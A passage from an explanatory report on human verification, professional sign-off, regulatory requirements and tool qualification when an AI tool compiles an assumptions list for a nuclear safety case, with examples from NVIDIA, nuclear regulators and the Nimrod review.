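To justify lighter review of the 400 safety-related entries, a team would need to test the model on documents like its own that the model had not seen before. An engineer and the model would each make the seven decisions separately. Experts would then judge both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model, so the test would also measure the engineer's errors. If the model made no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen entries, the team could be 95 percent confident that its serious error rate was below 1 percent, or about four of the 400 entries. Whether four such errors are acceptable depends on the harm they could cause. At an hour per entry, the engineer's part of the test alone would take 300 hours, which is hard to justify for one project but could be worthwhile for a company with many plants. The company would have to repeat the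 test whenever the model changed.

Another AI could not simply replace the experts as judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* warns that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI it grades. For example, a judge could detect one fake 3D image only by opening the 3D project. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

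Siddique doubts that any benchmark can settle the matter, because the right answer depends on context, experts legitimately disagree, and people may discover missing hazards only through accidents. This is a strong objection to certifying an AI's list as complete. It is a weaker objection to judging individual decisions, because experts can compare two answers about the standby pump and agree that the one that doesn't account for the night shift is worse.

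If Mollick is right about which errors remain, the engineer's comparison of entries with their sources would be the first step to scale back, and the decisions about validity and consequence would be the last. The automatic checks take almost no effort, so there is little reason to drop them however good the models become.

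## Who signs, and what standards and regulators require

Once an engineer has decided which entries can support a safety claim, named people have to accept responsibility for those decisions. A licensing board, regulator or court can later hold them responsible for what they signed. The duties that come with signing mostly predate language models and apply to an AI-made list as they do to any other engineering work. Some standards also require evidence that the tool works if a project relies on it instead of a person.

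### Author, verifier and approver

Engineering documents commonly carry three signatures, although job titles vary between organisations.

| Role | What the signature means | For the example list |
|---|---|---|
| Author | I prepared this, and it is correct within its stated limits | The engineer who ran the tool, corrected the entries and made the seven decisions about each |
| Independent verifier | I checked the technical content and did not prepare it | A second engineer who examined the reasons for those decisions |
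| Approver | I have the authority to release this for a stated use, and I accept what is still open | The manager who decides whether the safety case can proceed while the standby pump entry is open |

The AI tool can't fill any of these roles, because nobody can question it under oath and it has no licence to revoke. Whoever keeps an entry from its output becomes that entry's author.

Verifiers can easily do too little. The design procedure at PPPL, an American fusion laboratory, requires a technical check, "not simply a drafting check". For the standby pump, a drafting check would confirm that the entry gives 30 minutes and cites the right page, while a technical check would establish whether anyone at the new plant can do the job in that time. The laboratory also allows a project to make the verifier ultimately responsible for the documents, so the team needs to settle at the start who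 has that responsibility.

The US Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2003), a standard for its facilities, requires an independent verifier to confirm that the designers identified the design's inputs and constraints correctly. A verifier who receives only the AI tool's finished list of inputs can't do this, because the list omits any input the tool missed. The verifier also needs the results of the search for omissions.

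### Independent verification in US nuclear law

The main American rule is Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR 50, the federal regulation on reactor licensing. *Design Control*, a guide for NRC inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reproduces it in full. It requires companies to check that a design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternative calculation or tests. The checkers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", but they may work for the same organisation. If a company relies on tests alone, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.

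On a plain reading, "individuals or groups" means people. A second AI model can help the verifier find errors, but its approval would not meet the requirement.

It is less obvious who counts as having performed the design. The engineer who reviews the list did not write the cooling analysis, so they could verify its 30-minute figure. But if they decide that 40 minutes is acceptable, or ask for a pump that starts automatically, they have contributed to the design, and someone else must verify that decision.

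The record should also include the kind of check the verifier made. Lara and colleagues define "verification" as checking that information in design-basis documents matches its sources, and "design review" as independent confirmation that the design can perform its safety functions. A verifier who wrote only "verified" beside the standby pump could have meant either.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for American plants that would scale quality assurance to each item's contribution to safety and risk. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, it would also remove NRC oversight of suppliers where appropriate. A plant that bought an AI-made list from a supplier might then have to rely more on its own checks. The final rule is planned for 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's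 *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September.

### Competence and responsible charge

In the UK, Licence Condition 12 of every nuclear site licence requires the operator to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced people ("SQEP") carry out duties that may affect safety. The test applies to the duty rather than the job title, so an expert on pumps may be SQEP for the standby pump entry but not for the maximum flood level. One engineer is unlikely to be competent to judge all 2,000 entries, so specialists may have to sign for different parts of the list.

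In North America, engineering licences also impose a personal duty, which American licensing boards call "responsible charge". *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) applies this duty to the use of AI. An engineer may seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work. They must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They must also have had the authority to change or reject the work while it was in progress, so an engineer who first sees the list on the day of signing would not qualify.

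Two of the North Carolina provisions are hard to apply to an assumptions list. An engineer must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This is more naturally read as requiring the skill and documents to compile the list by hand than as requiring the engineer to do it, since the tool would then save no work. The guidelines also tell engineers to give an AI only data they have verified as accurate and complete. Design documents contain unproven assumptions, so the team can verify that it has the right revisions but not that every statement in them is true. The board could usefully clarify both provisions.

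The most specific guidance for language models comes from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the province's engineering regulator, requires engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers and to document the results. Because suppliers rarely disclose what their models learned from, engineers who use a language model must also:

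- check the supplier's reputation and the limitations it has published
- show that the tool suits the task
- document and assess any sources the tool retrieves from
- review its output more closely than they otherwise would

An engineer can't blame the software in a disciplinary case. PEGNL also requires them to tell clients when AI has materially influenced a document.

Other professional bodies, including the ACEC Research Institute in the United States (*Leading Through AI Risk*, 2026) and Engineers Europe (*Advice Note on AI*, 2026), agree that the engineer stays responsible. Such statements differ in legal force. NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards, adopted a position in 2025 that calls for independent checks of AI output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence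 in Engineering and Surveying* (January 2026), noting that the position was not part of Idaho law. Criterion III, by contrast, is a federal regulation, and engineers who fail to follow PEGNL's guideline could face discipline.

### When the team must qualify the tool

Tool qualification means producing evidence that a project can rely on a tool for a stated task. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial control systems use different tests to decide when a project needs qualification. These standards cover software and electronics development, so they may not formally apply to a search of a nuclear plant's documents, but their tests are still useful for judging how much a project depends on its tool.

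**DO-178C**, the standard for aircraft software, requires a tool to be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The level of evidence depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. A companion standard, DO-330, sets the requirements for five qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. For the most critical software, a tool whose output becomes part of that software needs TQL-1. A tool that can fail only by missing an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team uses its results to justify skipping other work.

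**ISO 26262**, the car industry's standard, combines two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool cannot introduce or miss an error in a safety-related item, and TI2 otherwise. For a TI2 tool, the team then rates its confidence that people or other measures would prevent or detect the tool's errors:

| Confidence in preventing or detecting the error | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
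| High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not required |
| Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Required |
| Low (TD3) | TCL3 | Required, generally with stronger methods |

**IEC 61508**, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts tools by what their failure could do to the software. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running software. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it could miss a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, could put an error into the software. The team must assess how much it relies on T2 and T3 tools and how they could fail, and T3 tools need the strongest evidence.

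The table applies these tests to the assumptions tool as if the example project were developing the most critical kind of software.

| How the project uses the list | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers check every entry and don't rely on the list being complete | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 | T1 |
| Engineers check every entry, but the tool replaces their own search for assumptions | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if they also skip other work | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T2 |
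| Software takes alarm settings straight from the list, and nobody checks them | TQL-1 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T3 |

Engineers check every entry in the first two cases. The first needs no qualification, but the second does, because even a full expert review of the entries can't reveal an omission.

The blind reading of 540 random pages doesn't solve this, because it covers only 4.5 percent of the documents and would find about one missing assumption in 22, which is far from high confidence of detection. To justify TD1 for omissions, people would have to search the remaining pages too, and the tool would then save no time.

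Qualifying the tool for completeness would also be difficult, because the team would have to define what the tool must achieve and then show that it does. No language model is likely to meet a requirement to find every assumption, and a requirement to find 95 percent would leave the team to justify missing the other 5 percent. The evidence would apply only to the version tested. Siddique proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including the people, instead of the tool. For most projects, it is simpler to use the tool's list of assumptions without relying on it to be complete.

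### How NVIDIA classified an AI reviewer

NVIDIA has applied the ISO 26262 test to a similar tool. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI that reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars. It checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller ones. It can report problems but can't edit requirements.

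The engineers divided the tool's work into eight phases. Five follow fixed rules, two combine rules with AI, and one relies mainly on language models. They then identified four errors that could affect the results:

- The tool receives garbled input.
- A fault in the output file reverses a verdict.
- The AI reports a problem that doesn't exist.
- The AI misses a real problem, which then surfaces late in development or affects safety.

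They rated the tool TI2 because it could hide an error in a safety-related requirement even without editing anything. They chose TD1 because they expected safeguards in the tool, the review process and later development work to prevent or catch its mistakes. The expected result was TCL1, so the tool would not need qualification, but they required that it never be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. They also tuned it to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms because they considered these less harmful than missed problems.

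The TD1 rating is the hardest part to defend. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool by the volume of work, because thousands of items produce tens of millions of pairs, which would take people tens of thousands of working days to compare. (5,000 items make about 12.5 million pairs.) If people can't compare all those pairs, they can't catch every conflict the tool misses. Confidence that those conflicts will be caught then depends on later stages such as testing, and the presentation gives no miss rate for those stages or for the tool.

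The tool adds to the existing human review, so if it misses a conflict that nobody would have looked for, that conflict is no harder to find than before. This argument fails if managers cut the human review because the tool exists, and the engineers themselves list complacency among the risks. They also hope to let AI write requirements later, with the AI reviewer checking its work. That would need a new classification, because the current one depends on people reviewing the requirements and on the AI being unable to change them.

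### What nuclear regulators have published

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They sorted uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. An assumptions tool that supports a safety case resembles their example of a system that helps people design safety equipment. People have time to check its output, but an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety, so the regulators called for robust verification. Their questions for classifying a tool closely match those in the standards: whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss one, and whether people can verify its output by other means.

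The three regulators stated that the paper was neither a requirement nor guidance. A month later, the NRC published a review that found its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Existing duties, such as those in Criterion III, therefore still apply to AI-assisted reviews.

The NRC has since begun work on a paper with France's ASNR and Germany's GRS about how to use and evaluate language-processing tools in nuclear oversight. The American part covers classifying event reports from operating plants. The paper was still in development when the NRC updated its page on 5 November 2026. It is mainly for regulators, but its methods for testing a tool against expert judgement could also help a plant operator.

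Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The report lists writing safety cases as a possible use of generative AI. It warns that testing can establish only a limited amount about systems whose expected behaviour nobody has fully specified. It recommends analysing the whole system, including the people in it, before analysing the AI component. This is close to Siddique's idea of qualifying the workflow.

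### The dispute over AI in nuclear licensing

Some safety specialists think language models should have no part in preparing licensing documents. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the industry misunderstands what licensing is for. They see writing the documents as a way to make sure the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. A company that generates the documents with a language model could meet the formal requirements without gaining that understanding.

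They illustrate this with a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a nuclear plant's licence renewal application. Anyone who needed that help, they argue, would not be SQEP and could not work on the application. They also argue that:

- models make subtle errors in convincing text, which reviewers tend to trust
- careful review would probably take longer than writing the documents without AI
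- attackers could tamper with a model or extract sensitive nuclear information from it

Their evidence on accuracy is dated. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, but the questions were deliberately hard and the models had to answer from memory. An assumptions tool works from documents it is given, and models have improved greatly since the test. The evidence on time is also indirect, since it comes from a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. The Idaho analysts expected to save half their writing time, but nobody measured whether they did.

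The industry argues mainly that AI will speed up work while people stay in charge. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, describes AI drafts as "ready for review and refinement". The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy*, an outline from an industry group, calls for guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases, written rules on human involvement, and a way for staff to report when an AI's output conflicts with their own judgement. These measures would address some of the concerns about errors.

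The outline also proposes an operating model with "proportionally fewer human resources dedicated to safety case development". The two sides disagree mainly about this proposal, and better models won't settle the disagreement. Engineers may understand the plant better if AI frees them from searching documents to spend longer on questions like night staffing. But if the company removes those engineers, Guerra and Khlaaf's objection holds even if every entry in the list is correct.

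The security concern also applies to an assumptions tool, because the 12,000 pages may include details that would help an attacker. Before uploading anything, the team needs to know where the tool sends the documents and who can read them.

### The Nimrod safety case

People can also sign documents they don't understand. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

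*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had presented the work as complete although about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and about 30 percent were unclassified. QinetiQ supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports, and the Ministry's team had not read them carefully. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

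The safety case nominally had an author, an independent adviser and an approver, and each could be reassured by the others' involvement. Three people who each notice 80 percent of the bad entries in a list will together miss fewer than 1 percent, provided their misses are unrelated. But if the second and third sign because the first did, 20 percent still go undetected.

### What the sign-off record should contain

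A useful record shows what each person examined and what they left unresolved. The North Carolina board expects engineers to keep records of inputs, processing methods and validation, and PEGNL expects them to record the tool's version and its role in the work. Under Criterion III, the record must also show that the verifier was independent. The Nimrod case is a reason to put the number of open items where the approver will see it.

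For the example project, suppose that 31 of the 400 safety-related entries, including the standby pump, are still open. The record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Open items | 31 of 400 safety-related entries, each with an owner and a date |
| Subject | Assumptions list, version 3, with 2,000 entries from the attached list of documents and revisions |
| Permitted use | 369 entries may go into the register. The rest are a search aid. The list is not evidence of completeness |
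| Role of AI | Extracted entries and suggested duplicates; tool, model and instruction versions attached |
| Check of entries | All 400 checked against their sources. Of the other 1,600, a random 100 were clean, so up to 45 could be bad |
| Search for omissions | 540 random pages read. About 220 stated assumptions are probably missing, and possibly many more |
| People | Name, role and relevant experience of each signatory, with what they read and when |
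| Disagreements | The verifier wants the pump drills held at night; the author considers daytime drills enough |
| Events that reopen it | A revised source document, a new run of the tool or a new use for the list |

The approver need not read every entry, but the record should show which ones they read. Someone who had the full list open for 20 minutes had 0.6 seconds per entry, too little time to read them all. An auditor can also pick an entry and ask the signatories to explain it without notes. An engineer who was in responsible charge should be able to explain why 30 minutes may be too short for the standby pump.

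Signatories also need a practical way to refuse. The form should let them accept some entries and reject others, with reasons. If a manager then asks a different engineer to sign, that engineer should see the first engineer's reasons, and both decisions should stay in the record.
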